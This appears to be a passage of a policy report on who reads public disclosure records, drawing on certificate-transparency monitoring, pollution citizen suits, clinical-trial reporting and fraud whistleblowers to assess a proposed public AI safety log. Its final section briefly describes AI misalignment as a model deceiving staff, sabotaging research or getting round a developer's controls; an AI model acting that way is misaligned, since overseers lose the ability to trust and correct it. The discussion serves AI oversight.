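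Fina's mistakes were easy for these readers to spot because the certificates named a fictional organisation, TEST D.D., and mostly listed domains that nobody had registered. The readers were also fortunate that the certificates were in the logs at all. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of the software that would connect to 1.1.1.1 doesn't, and Cloudflare called the detection lucky.

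### When a bad certificate looks normal

An alert to the domain owner did work at Facebook. The Hacker News (2016) reported that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt had issued duplicate certificates for several fb.com addresses and that Facebook's own monitoring service detected them immediately. Outside companies host some of Facebook's sites, so an unexpected certificate could be a contractor's routine work or a forgery, and Facebook had a security team that could find out which.

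The messaging service jabber.ru had no such alert. On 16 October 2023 its administrator connected to it and saw a warning that a certificate had expired, although every certificate on the server was current. According to *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP* (ValdikSS, 2023), someone had inserted a machine between the users and the servers in Germany and was decrypting the traffic. The attacker had obtained certificates from Let's Encrypt to do this, then failed to renew one of them.

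The investigators searched the logs only then, and found six certificates that jabber.ru had never requested. The first dated from 18 April. The interception had certainly been running since July, and possibly since April, and it affected every connection to the service's main port. ValdikSS suspected that German police had ordered it. An email alert could have exposed the attack on its first day, but the administrators learned of it six months later, because the attacker was careless.

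Apparently no outsider had noticed the certificates either, and it's hard to see how one could have. They differed from the real ones only in small ways, such as covering jabber.ru and its sister domain xmpp.ru together. They would have looked ordinary to anyone who didn't know which certificates the administrators had requested.

The administrators had a stake and the necessary knowledge, but not a company's resources. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* suggests that Cert Spotter is probably too expensive for many volunteer-run services, although they could run its open-source software themselves.

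A false entry in an AI log would be more likely to resemble jabber.ru's certificates than Fina's, because a developer that wanted to hide a bad result would record a believable one. Outside readers might catch mistakes, such as a wrong model name or a skipped required test, but still miss deliberate deception as long as the developer was careful.

### What the incident records show

These cases are famous partly because they are unusual, so it would help to know who usually finds bad certificates. In *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, Serrano, Hadan and Camp of Indiana University examined more than 1,300 reports, most of them from Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. They kept 379 incidents, running up to February 2019, with enough evidence that a certificate authority or someone working with it had erred.

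The authorities reported 67 of the 379, or 18%. Other people reported the remaining 312, but Serrano and colleagues don't separate them into domain owners, browser makers and unconnected outsiders. Abbott, Blasio and colleagues (2025), also at Indiana, analysed 597 reports from 2001 to 2021. Their abstract covers the causes of incidents and the parties at fault, but gives no figures on who reported them. The published totals therefore don't show what share domain owners found.

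The types of incident give some indirect evidence. These are five of the categories that Serrano and colleagues used:

| Type of incident | Total | Reported by the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate contents that break the industry's rules | 146 | 34 |
| Faulty information about revoked certificates | 39 | 6 |
| Possible issuance of rogue certificates | 18 | 5 |
| Rogue certificates | 12 | 0 |
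| Break-ins at an authority or a related company | 11 | 3 |

A domain owner's private knowledge is most useful for the last three categories, which make up 41 incidents, or about one in nine. Most of the others involve a broken rule that a stranger could notice, often using software that checks certificates against the format rules. Even if every owner watched diligently, owners could still account for a small share of the total. They may also be missing from the records because an owner who complains directly to an authority and gets the certificate revoked the next day has no need to file a public report.

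Authorities reported none of the twelve incidents involving rogue certificates. They reported 24 of the 91 incidents caused by software bugs, but only 5 of the 52 that Serrano and colleagues attributed to business decisions or testing, in which the authority knowingly broke a rule. If AI developers behave similarly, a log that relied on them to report their own incidents would contain mostly accidental ones.

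More recent figures come from a dashboard of 1,690 incidents recorded in Bugzilla between 2014 and 2025. Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, a blog post from March 2026, gives these shares:

| Who found the incident | Share |
|---|---|
| Root programs, the teams at browser and operating-system makers that decide which authorities to trust | 52% |
| Automated tools run by outsiders | 14% |
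| The authorities themselves | 9% |
| Not broken down | 25% |

Domain owners aren't listed as a group here either, and even if they made up the whole last row, the root programs would have found twice as many incidents. But the 52% could be too high. Mozilla's *CA/Incident Dashboard* lets anyone open a report about an authority, but root-program staff may sometimes open one after a tip from somebody like Ayer, and it isn't clear who would then be credited with finding the incident.

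Still, the largest group of people who find bad certificates appears to be salaried staff at companies that can punish a certificate authority. They are more like the permanent committee staff who oversee agencies for Congress than like a bank protecting its name. Their employers do have a stake, because a browser that accepts forged certificates endangers its own users.

Their attention has thinned out, though. In 2017 Mozilla's staff took part in the discussion of 79% of incidents. By 2025 they took part in 8%, and Chrome's team, which is now the most active, in 18%. The number of incidents had roughly doubled. Microsoft trusts more root certificates than any other company, 346 of them, and Unmitigated Risk found no comment from it on any of the 1,690 incidents. Fina was on Microsoft's list. (Staff can read a report without commenting on it, so these figures may understate how much they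 read.)

Action was slow even when the evidence was public. The dashboard lists 16 occasions when browser makers and others withdrew trust from an authority, and in 10 of them the authority already had a documented pattern of failures. The median time from an authority's first recorded incident to its removal was 3.2 years. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

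Outsiders can also test an authority without reading any records. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* begins with a case from 2008, before the logs existed. Mike Zusman registered an official-sounding email address at Microsoft's live.com and used it to persuade the authority Thawte to give him a certificate for the entire domain. Outsiders can test a released AI model in much the same way, by trying to get it to do what its developer says it won't.

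### Whether the monitoring services see everything

Few domain owners read a log themselves, because it contains far too many records. *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, by Li, Lin and colleagues, identifies the smallest set of logs that an owner would have to follow to see every certificate that Chrome accepts. Those logs grew by about 5 million records (28 gigabytes) a day in 2018, and by more than 7 million a day by 2020. *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, by Sun, Lin and colleagues, gives a total of 15 million a day for 2022, counting both precertificates and finished certificates.

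Owners therefore rely on services that download the logs and pick out the relevant entries. In October 2018, Li and colleagues looked up 6,000 websites on the five search services then active: crt.sh, SSLMate, Censys, Google's and Facebook's. None returned all the certificates for every site. For some sites, even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete. Sun and colleagues, citing these tests, say the services missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates.

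To find out why, Sun and colleagues built a program they call a watcher, which monitors the monitors. It works as follows:

1. The program asks several services for all the certificates of the same domain.
2. It combines their answers into a reference list, on the assumption that a certificate missed by one service will probably turn up in another.
3. It compares each service's answer with the list.
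4. It looks for features that the missing certificates have in common, which point to the likely fault.

They ran it for 52 days in early 2020 on 4,000 randomly chosen domains and found 14 flaws in six services. Entrust's search, for example, treated capital and small letters as different. An attacker could have requested a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which browsers would accept, and a domain owner who searched Entrust for the usual spelling would not have found it.

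The completeness tests date from 2018 to 2020, and Sun and colleagues told the operators about the flaws, so the services may well be better now. Newer measurements are hard to find, which is a little worrying because the number of records to process had at least doubled by 2022.

An AI log would be small enough for anyone to download in full, so its readers could avoid this problem. They would face a version of it if they relied on other people's summaries. Sun and colleagues' method would still help if the people writing them worked independently and didn't all miss the same thing.

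### Alerts that people stop reading

A complete monitoring service can worsen alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings after too many harmless ones. Alert fatigue explains much of Cloudflare's failure to catch the bad certificates for 1.1.1.1.

Around 2016, Mozilla's staff considered setting up certificate alerts for their own domains. One participant in the Bugzilla discussion expected automation to produce a few thousand certificates every 90 days, which would be very hard for anyone to keep up with, and suggested watching only the most important sites. Another counted 214 trusted certificates for Firefox and Mozilla domains, all but seven of them from DigiCert, and saw no point in monitoring DigiCert.

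Ignoring DigiCert would have hidden 97% of those certificates. It would also have hidden any certificate that DigiCert issued by mistake or under pressure from an attacker. Ignoring Let's Encrypt would have hidden all the certificates used against jabber.ru.

Cloudflare's customers had the same trouble. Yang and Nakarikanti explain in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that by 2026 the company was sending alerts for more than 650,000 customer domains. Cloudflare also obtains certificates for its customers and may renew each one up to six times a year, and every renewal set off an alert. One customer who turned off the alerts on all their sites wrote, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end."

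Cloudflare knew which certificates it had ordered, but its alert system had no access to that information. Simply sharing the fingerprint of each finished certificate didn't help, because the precertificate enters the log first and had already triggered an alert by then. The engineers needed something that existed before either of them, and chose the public key:

1. When Cloudflare orders a certificate, it creates a new pair of keys and stores a hash of the public one.
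2. When a certificate for a customer's domain appears in a log, the alert system hashes the public key inside it.
3. If the two hashes match, Cloudflare ordered the certificate and the customer hears nothing. If there is no match, the customer gets an email.

This is safer than ignoring an entire authority. A forger who applied to Cloudflare's usual authority would have a different key, so Cloudflare would still send the alert. Customers continue to receive alerts about certificates they obtained elsewhere and uploaded.

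Filters like this will soon matter more. The industry has voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate to 47 days by 2029. A company that replaced 1,000 certificates that often would get about 21 harmless alerts a day. If a forged certificate appeared once in ten years, it would be one alert among roughly 78,000. (The thousand certificates and the single forgery are invented for the example.)

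Readers of an AI log would not have to deal with 21 alerts a day, but they could still tire of slow work that turned up nothing. They also couldn't use a filter like Cloudflare's, which removes everything the owner knows to be genuine, because outsiders don't know which AI safety approvals are sound. They could save effort only by guessing which approvals deserve attention, as Mozilla's staff proposed to do with their most important sites.

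### Who pays for the monitoring

Sun and colleagues list twelve monitoring services, ten of which were running when they wrote. The main ones get their money from three kinds of payer:

| Payer | Services |
|---|---|
| Subscribers | SSLMate's Cert Spotter |
| Large internet companies | Cloudflare, Facebook, Google (suspended) |
| Certificate authorities | crt.sh, which Sectigo maintains; Entrust; DigiCert |

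Facebook first built its monitor for its own domains. Kerner (2016), in *Facebook Debuts Certificate Transparency Monitoring Tool*, reported the release of a free public version that let anyone search for certificates and receive alerts. Cloudflare includes alerts in every plan, even the free one. For both companies, monitoring is a small addition to a much larger business that already needs the data.

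These services exist because many domain owners want to know about their own certificates. They don't depend on donations or on rewards for catching an authority's misconduct. The free search pages that outsiders use are largely a by-product of the demand from domain owners. Zhang, Cloudflare's staff and the jabber.ru investigators all used one of these pages, crt.sh. An AI safety log would not have a comparable customer base, so somebody would have to fund the monitoring for its own sake.

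Authorities have some reason to pay for tools that expose authorities' mistakes, since they sell certificates to the people who want the alerts, and a tool that covers the whole industry also covers their competitors. Criticising a competitor can be risky, however. In *DigiCert*, a complaint posted on Bugzilla, Sectigo's general counsel, Holland, says that DigiCert's lawyers wrote to Sectigo about its compliance chief's comments on a DigiCert incident. By Holland's account, the lawyers expected Sectigo to make sure that such statements stopped. Holland responded by publishing the letter.

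A service run as a sideline can also disappear when its owner loses interest. Sun and colleagues list two suspended services. One was CT-Observatory, which stopped in September 2018, and the other was Google's search page, even though Google's engineers had invented Certificate Transparency. When Cloudflare investigated the 1.1.1.1 certificates, its own monitor had no convenient search page, so its staff relied on crt.sh and later thanked Sectigo for keeping it running.

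## Evidence from pollution reports, clinical trials and corporate fraud

Domain owners pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the services that read certificate logs. Few people have as direct a reason to pay someone to find polluted rivers, unreported drug trials or accounting fraud, because the harm is spread over many people who may never learn of it. Outsiders still find violations in all three fields. Lawyers' fees, a charitable grant and shares of fines have paid for much of this work, and the results have differed greatly.

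### Factories that report on themselves

Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory needs a permit to discharge pollutants into a river. The permit limits each pollutant and requires the factory to keep monitoring reports of what it discharges. The permit and the reports are public, so a reader can often find a violation by comparing a reported discharge with its limit.

Section 505 of the act gives such readers standing. Under the U.S. Code's *Citizen suits* provision, a case goes as follows:

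1. A citizen identifies a violation. For this purpose a citizen is anyone with an interest that the violation harms or may harm.
2. The citizen notifies the polluter, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then waits 60 days.
3. If the government is already diligently prosecuting the polluter in court, the citizen cannot bring a separate suit.
4. Otherwise the citizen can sue in federal court, which may order the polluter to comply and impose penalties.
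5. The court may award legal costs, including reasonable fees for lawyers and expert witnesses, to a side that wins or substantially wins.

The penalties go to the US Treasury. Gardner's *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (2025) recounts that supporters of the act wanted citizens to keep a share because they feared few violations would otherwise lead to legal action. Congress rejected the idea. A group that sues over violations it finds in the reports can recover its costs if it wins, but it gets no share of the penalty.

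Recovering costs does little by itself to encourage routine reading, because nobody refunds the cost of reading a report that shows no violations. In the inspection game described earlier, refunding the $20,000 cost of reading after each catch would lower the break-even violation rate only from 20% to about 17%. The Clean Water Act works better than this suggests because its reports cost little to read and many show violations.

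Even so, environmental groups brought fewer than ten cases a year against polluting companies before 1980, according to Gardner. Federal enforcement then weakened under President Reagan. *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021) cites one account that notices of environmental suits rose from 6 in 1981 to 178 in 1984.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, a large environmental group, concentrated on the Clean Water Act because it was much easier to enforce than other environmental laws. According to *Citizen suit enforcement*, companies' monitoring reports clearly showed whether they were complying, and courts came to accept the reports as sufficient evidence of a violation unless the company could rebut them. Thomas (1987), in *Citizen Suits and the NPDES Program*, linked the growth in suits partly to rulings that held companies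 liable based solely on the figures they had reported.

### The limit set in Gwaltney

Reports from one company, Gwaltney of Smithfield, led to a Supreme Court case in 1987. Gwaltney ran a meatpacking plant on the Pagan River in Virginia. Between October 1981 and August 1984, it exceeded its limits 87 times for one measure of nitrogen, 34 times for chlorine and 31 times for fecal bacteria. Two environmental groups gave notice in February 1984 and sued in June. By then the company had installed new treatment equipment, and its last recorded violation was in May.

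The Court ruled that citizens cannot sue over violations that are wholly in the past. They must allege in good faith that the violations are continuing or intermittent, though they don't have to prove this before the case begins. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Marshall reasoned that the purpose of the 60-day notice is to give a polluter time to comply and so make the suit unnecessary. He also worried that citizens could undo an agency's bargains, for example by suing for a penalty that the agency had waived months earlier in return for the polluter installing expensive new equipment.

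The ruling weakens the incentive to read the reports. A group that spends months on them may get a factory to clean up within the 60 days and then have no case in which to recover its costs. The ruling also weakens deterrence, because a factory can pollute until somebody notices and then stop, although the government can still seek penalties for past violations.

Plaintiffs must also show that the pollution affects them. Gardner describes groups doing this by, for example, buying a plane ticket to visit the Everglades. The Supreme Court made it somewhat easier to sue in *Laidlaw* (2000). *Rekindling an Old Flame* (2000) explains that the Court accepted that penalties paid to the Treasury can help a plaintiff when violations are ongoing, because they encourage the polluter to stop.

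### Who sues, and where

Few people use their right to sue polluters. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun cite Mark Ryan's count of 567 Clean Water Act complaints between 2007 and 2016 against defendants other than the federal government. They estimate that citizens bring about 80 suits a year against polluters under the three main pollution laws, compared with about 2,500 federal enforcement orders. These totals are rough because the government doesn't track citizen suits carefully. Gardner considers the Justice Department's figures far too low.

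A few environmental organisations file a large share of the suits against polluters. In a sample of court records that Adelman and Reilly-Diakun examined, the California Sportfishing Protection Alliance filed 43 of the 109 suits in California, and two organisations filed about three quarters of those in Washington State. Clean Water Act cases made up more than 85% of the suits that environmental organisations brought against polluters. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun attribute this to the reporting rules, which make violations relatively easy to spot.

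Pollution suits depend on where environmental groups are located as well as on the pollution itself. Of the 567 complaints Ryan studied, 219 were in California, one was in New Jersey and none were in Michigan. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun found that the number of environmental organisations in a state helped predict the number of pollution suits there, while the rigor of government enforcement did not. They conclude that the suits mostly strengthen enforcement in states that already take it seriously.

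Gardner reached a similar but less stark conclusion by studying the notices that citizens must send before suing. He matched 2,907 notices to court records and found that 1,108 had led to suits. Groups that had sent at least 50 notices over ten years accounted for more than a third of the notices. With other factors held constant, a county's chance of seeing a notice in a given year was about 3.8% in a state with 81 environmental groups and about 5.5% in a state with 1,094. Distance helps explain the pattern. The Sierra Club's records show that it turned down cases it considered strong because they were too far from its San Francisco headquarters.

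The groups did fill some gaps left by the EPA. In places with many groups, they sent more notices when the agency had identified fewer violations. But experienced groups were much more likely to follow a notice with a lawsuit where the EPA had already imposed heavy penalties. Gardner suggests they may have been using the agency's evidence to win settlements, or may have thought its penalties too low.

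A public AI log might get similarly uneven attention. Its readers could concentrate on developers near their offices or on dangers they already know how to test for.

### Whether the suits improve compliance

The best evidence on this question concerns regulators. In *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, Langpap and Shimshack (2010) used differences between judges to help separate the effect of citizen suits from other factors that might make both suits and government action more common. They found that the suits led regulators to monitor more but impose significantly fewer sanctions. They did not measure how polluters responded, which determines whether this combination made rivers cleaner.

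The evidence is limited and mixed. In the 1980s, government officials told the Environmental Law Institute that a large portion of citizens' notices concerned violations that deserved action, including some the EPA had missed and others it had given low priority. But the California Water Boards, which regulate water pollution in the state, have questioned whether a citizen suit adds anything when they are already acting on the same violations. Some suits probably made factories stop polluting sooner, but the studies don't establish how many.

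### The objection about easy cases

Critics have long argued that groups pick easy violations to collect legal fees. *A Cottage Industry* (Allen Matkins, 2026) describes in detail how groups find targets in California's public stormwater database, send template notices, and count on companies to settle to avoid the cost of a defense. Allen Matkins defends companies against these suits, so it has an interest in the argument. *Of sewage spills and citizen suits* (Green Nylen and Kiparsky, 2016) examines a similar use of the state's public sewage spill records.

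Allen Matkins breaks down one settlement, in which an aluminum manufacturer agreed to pay about $325,500:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Plaintiff's lawyers and costs | $185,500 |
| Environmental projects run by others | $100,000 |
| Plaintiff group, for monitoring compliance | $40,000 |

The company paid separately for improvements at its plant, so the table understates what the suit did for the river. The $40,000 paid the group to keep reading after the case ended, which an ordinary award of legal costs would not do. Allen Matkins also points out that a foundation that often receives the project money has made grants to groups that bring these suits. Gardner regards project money as an informal substitute for the share of penalties that Congress refused.

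Adelman and Reilly-Diakun reject the idea that fees drive the suits. Environmental groups received fees in only 17% of their cases, and they won more often than other kinds of plaintiff. But the fee figures come almost entirely from suits against the federal government. In Ryan's data, nearly all the suits against other defendants ended in settlements, which can include fees, as the aluminum company's settlement did. A high success rate doesn't rule out fees as a motive either, because a group that chose only easy cases would also win often.

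In Gardner's figures, the most experienced groups won or settled about half of the suits they filed, compared with about 70% for people who sued only once. These rates are hard to reconcile with the claim that the experienced groups take only the easiest cases.

None of these studies shows how many suits against factories concern late or incomplete paperwork. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun found procedural claims in almost 40% of the citizen suits they studied, but most of those suits were against government agencies under a range of environmental laws. Gwaltney's violations were certainly more than paperwork. Still, groups can sue most easily over pollution that a factory has measured and reported, so a factory that measures badly or falsifies its figures may avoid being sued.

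Finding violators used to take much more work. *Raising Clean Water Act Compliance* (1999) criticized the need for groups to spend resources identifying violators, and proposed that permit holders publish all their violations once a year. A log could include a similar field for the developer to state whether a model had crossed any threshold in the developer's safety framework. If the developer answered honestly, readers would know which records to check first.

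### Drug trials that never report

Trial sponsors can instead hide bad news by publishing nothing. If a company tests a drug in ten trials and publishes only the four that went well, doctors will think the drug works better than it does, and patients who suffer as a result are unlikely to find out why.

Congress addressed this in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). Sponsors of most trials of drugs and medical devices in the United States, apart from the earliest safety studies, must register them on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov and submit the results within a year of collecting the last data on each trial's main outcome. Sponsors can get more time in some cases, such as when a product is awaiting approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day results are late. Detailed regulations took effect in January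 2017, so the first results under them came due a year later.

In February 2018, a group at the University of Oxford led by the physician Ben Goldacre launched the FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website that checks whether sponsors comply. Its software does the following:

1. It downloads the registry every working day.
2. It picks out the trials that the law covers.
3. It works out when each trial's results are due, allowing for approved delays.
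4. It checks whether the sponsor has submitted results.
5. It publishes a ranking of sponsors, along with the fines that the government could have collected.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American charity, funded the project. The tracker's software costs little to run once written, so it largely avoids the problem of readers losing interest when they find nothing. It still needs a funder willing to pay for maintenance.

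DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, analysed 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had submitted results for 63.8% of them and had met the deadline for 40.9%. The median time from the end of data collection to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors outside the US government, and organisations that ran many trials complied much more often than those that ran few.

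The study gives a good picture of compliance because it covers every due trial that the software could identify. It can't show what would have happened without the tracker, since there was no comparison group of untracked sponsors. But compliance did not improve between July 2018 and the end of the study in September 2019, which suggests that publishing offenders' names had little further effect in that period.

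Journalists used the registry too. Charles Piller reported in the journal *Science* in January 2020 that, of 184 organisations with at least five trials due, 30 had never met a deadline. Two years later, the inspector general of the US health department checked 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency. Sponsors had met the rules in 35 of them and had submitted no results in 25.

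The FDA rarely used its powers. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, over a trial of a kidney cancer drug. By the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful of these notices and had fined nobody. But its less formal warning letters usually worked. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, looked at the fewer than 60 letters sent since 2013 and found that more than nine in ten recipients then submitted results, typically within weeks. A private letter from the regulator seems to have achieved more than a public ranking, although the FDA chose whom to write to, and other sponsors might have responded less readily.

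Something similar happened in Britain. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that non-commercial sponsors had reported only 11% of their due trials, compared with 68.1% for companies. A parliamentary committee then wrote to British universities asking them to explain, and many began posting overdue results. The tracker showed which sponsors had overdue results, and the committee gave them a reason to respond.

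FDAAA has no equivalent of section 505, so outsiders cannot sue a sponsor for missing results, though they can sometimes sue the government. The journalist Charles Seife and the former FDA official Peter Lurie did so, and in February 2020 a federal court ruled that the health department had wrongly exempted many older trials from the law. The ruling left enforcement against individual sponsors to the same agencies.

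### Who exposes corporate fraud

An accounting fraud is harder to see than a missing trial result, because its purpose is to make false accounts look ordinary. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Each company had assets of more than $750 million. They used court cases and press reports to trace who first brought each fraud to light:

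| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |

The SEC regulates company accounts and auditors are paid to check them, yet together they exposed about one in six of the corporate fraud cases. Employees exposed about as many, although it was not their job. Various others, including analysts, investors and short sellers, exposed the rest.

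Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees who exposed fraud often suffered for it. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the person was fired, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Journalists had more to gain from large cases, which could make their careers, but the prospect of a better reputation did little to motivate most other groups.

Financial rewards encouraged employees to expose fraud in health care. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and usually keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. The government buys a great deal of health care, so employees in that industry are especially likely to qualify. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The reward may not account for the entire gap, because the industries differ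 in other ways and the number of health care cases was small.

More fundamentally, the study includes only frauds that somebody exposed. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times. They based this on the additional frauds that came to light after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, which forced its clients to find new auditors and drew extra scrutiny to their books. Including the undetected two thirds could change the shares in the table considerably.

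### Awards and short selling

In 2010 Congress extended rewards to other kinds of securities fraud. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the informant between 10% and 30% of what it collects. The penalties fund the awards, so the program doesn't need a donor. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

The rewards also attracted many poor tips. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. A program that paid for reports about AI developers would need staff to screen them, or the people reading them would soon suffer from alert fatigue.

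*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that cases involving whistleblowers led to larger penalties and longer prison sentences, and that regulators started proceedings sooner. Whistleblowers may come forward about worse frauds, which would explain part of the difference. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards under the 2010 law with companies already exposed to similar state laws. Relative to the second group, the newly exposed companies became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud. This is better evidence for rewards than a count of tips because it concerns what companies did.

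Short sellers have another way to profit. They borrow a company's shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price and keep the difference. They can make a great deal of money if they discover a fraud before the market does, and more if they publish what they found. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, found that short selling in companies that misstated their accounts began to build up about 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct. Short selling was heavier when the misconduct was worse, and misconduct came to light sooner at companies with more short selling.

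Officials don't always welcome such readers. Short sellers and the *Financial Times* questioned the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years. In 2019 the German regulator temporarily banned new short sales of Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. The regulator had reason to be wary, since a short seller can also profit from a false accusation, but these critics were right. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist.

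### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

The three fields differ in how easily an outside reader can recognise a violation from the record, what that reader gains, and what they can do about it.

| | Pollution reports | Trial results | Corporate fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | High: a reported figure exceeds a fixed limit | High: a deadline has passed without results | Low: false accounts resemble true ones |
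| Reward | Legal costs and settlement money | Grants, publications | Share of penalties, trading profits, reputation |
| Recourse | Suing the polluter | Appealing to a regulator that seldom acts | Regulator, courts, share price |

The TrialsTracker shows that high legibility isn't enough. Its software found thousands of violations with very little work, but there was nobody to report them to who would reliably act. Environmental groups had to do more work for each case, but they could take the polluter to court themselves. In corporate fraud, large rewards led people to reveal information that outsiders could not have found by reading, and that information went to a regulator with real powers.

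Violations would be harder to identify in an AI log than in the pollution system. A regulator sets each factory's limits, and the factory must report its discharges even when they exceed those limits. An AI developer writes its own safety framework and can choose the test, so an embarrassing result may never reach the log. The groups that sue polluters also have members who fish or swim in a particular river, but a dangerous model has no comparable local group affected by it. A rule like the one in *Gwaltney*, which bars citizen suits over wholly past violations, would also suit AI badly. If a developer released a model before its safeguards were ready and fixed them a week later, the violation would be wholly in the past.

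The clinical trials system would be easier to copy. Software could check whether a required evaluation was missing from a log or an update was late. But the TrialsTracker can identify overdue results only because sponsors register their trials beforehand. Medical journals encouraged registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials. AI developers would likewise have to log their planned evaluations before running them, and would need a comparable reason to do so. Logging plans first would also make it harder to run a test ten times and record only the most convenient score. The tracker's method would still not show whether the logged results were true.

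False entries are closer to corporate fraud, where employees have been among the most useful informants. An AI developer's staff may know that a test went differently from the logged account. They could report this without a log, but an entry with a date and a named approver would give them a specific claim to contradict. However, whistleblower awards like the SEC's depend on a large penalty, and many of the promises in a safety framework are voluntary. An employee who revealed a broken promise might therefore expose no legal violation and receive no award.

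Short sellers are the least promising of these readers for an AI log. They can profit only if the developer's shares are traded and the news lowers the share price. Exposing a false safety entry about one model might barely affect a large technology company's share price, especially if the people in danger were neither its customers nor its shareholders.

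## Watchdogs, academics and journalists as readers of AI disclosures

AI developers publish safety frameworks and system cards, though they don't keep a public log. System cards are reports that accompany new models and describe their tests and safeguards. An unpaid researcher, a tiny nonprofit, panels of academics and a few reporters have all read these disclosures closely. Their experience is the most direct evidence of how a log's readers would fare.

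### A scorecard run by one person

Zach Stein-Perlman launched the website AI Lab Watch in 2024 with no funding and no organisation behind him. He listed actions that would make AI development safer and scored companies on whether they took them. He had hoped to attract public attention, but by the launch he had realised the site wasn't on course to get it. He asked readers to help him find an institution to house the project.

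He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were better than any available substitute. He saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

Stein-Perlman's commentary was often more useful than the scores. When OpenAI replaced its safety framework in April 2025, he compared the old and new versions in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In the old version, OpenAI had promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluation results. He wrote that OpenAI had ignored this promise and another to test versions of its models specially trained for dangerous tasks. Under the new version, outsiders review a release only if OpenAI thinks it is warranted, which he called weaker but more honest.

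Companies had no obligation to answer Stein-Perlman. In *AI Lab Watch*, the newsletter that went with the site, he called xAI's safety framework "dreadful", and a week after first publishing the criticism he noted that xAI hadn't replied. The newsletter ran to 20 free issues, the last in September 2025, and no new issue had appeared nine months later.

Stein-Perlman's conviction kept him reading AI disclosures for well over a year, but he had no colleague to take over when he stopped.

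### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had one full-time employee in 2025. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, explained on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* that he applies tactics from animal rights campaigns to AI companies. In February 2026, the group accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law, SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

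OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The two sides disagreed about what safeguards this rating required. Three passages in the framework bear on the question:

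| Passage | Content | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a High cybersecurity rating | Requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", without mentioning autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Description of the risk, in the same row of the same table | Describes how a model could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI's |
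| Separate table of capabilities that OpenAI is still studying | Gives a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" when a model has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category | OpenAI's, but only weakly |

Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a full cyberattack, without human direction. The last passage only weakly supports OpenAI because it covers every category of danger, so it would still have a use in biology even if a High cybersecurity rating alone triggered the safeguards.

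Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported for *Fortune* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. OpenAI had already written in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and had promised to clarify it in future versions.

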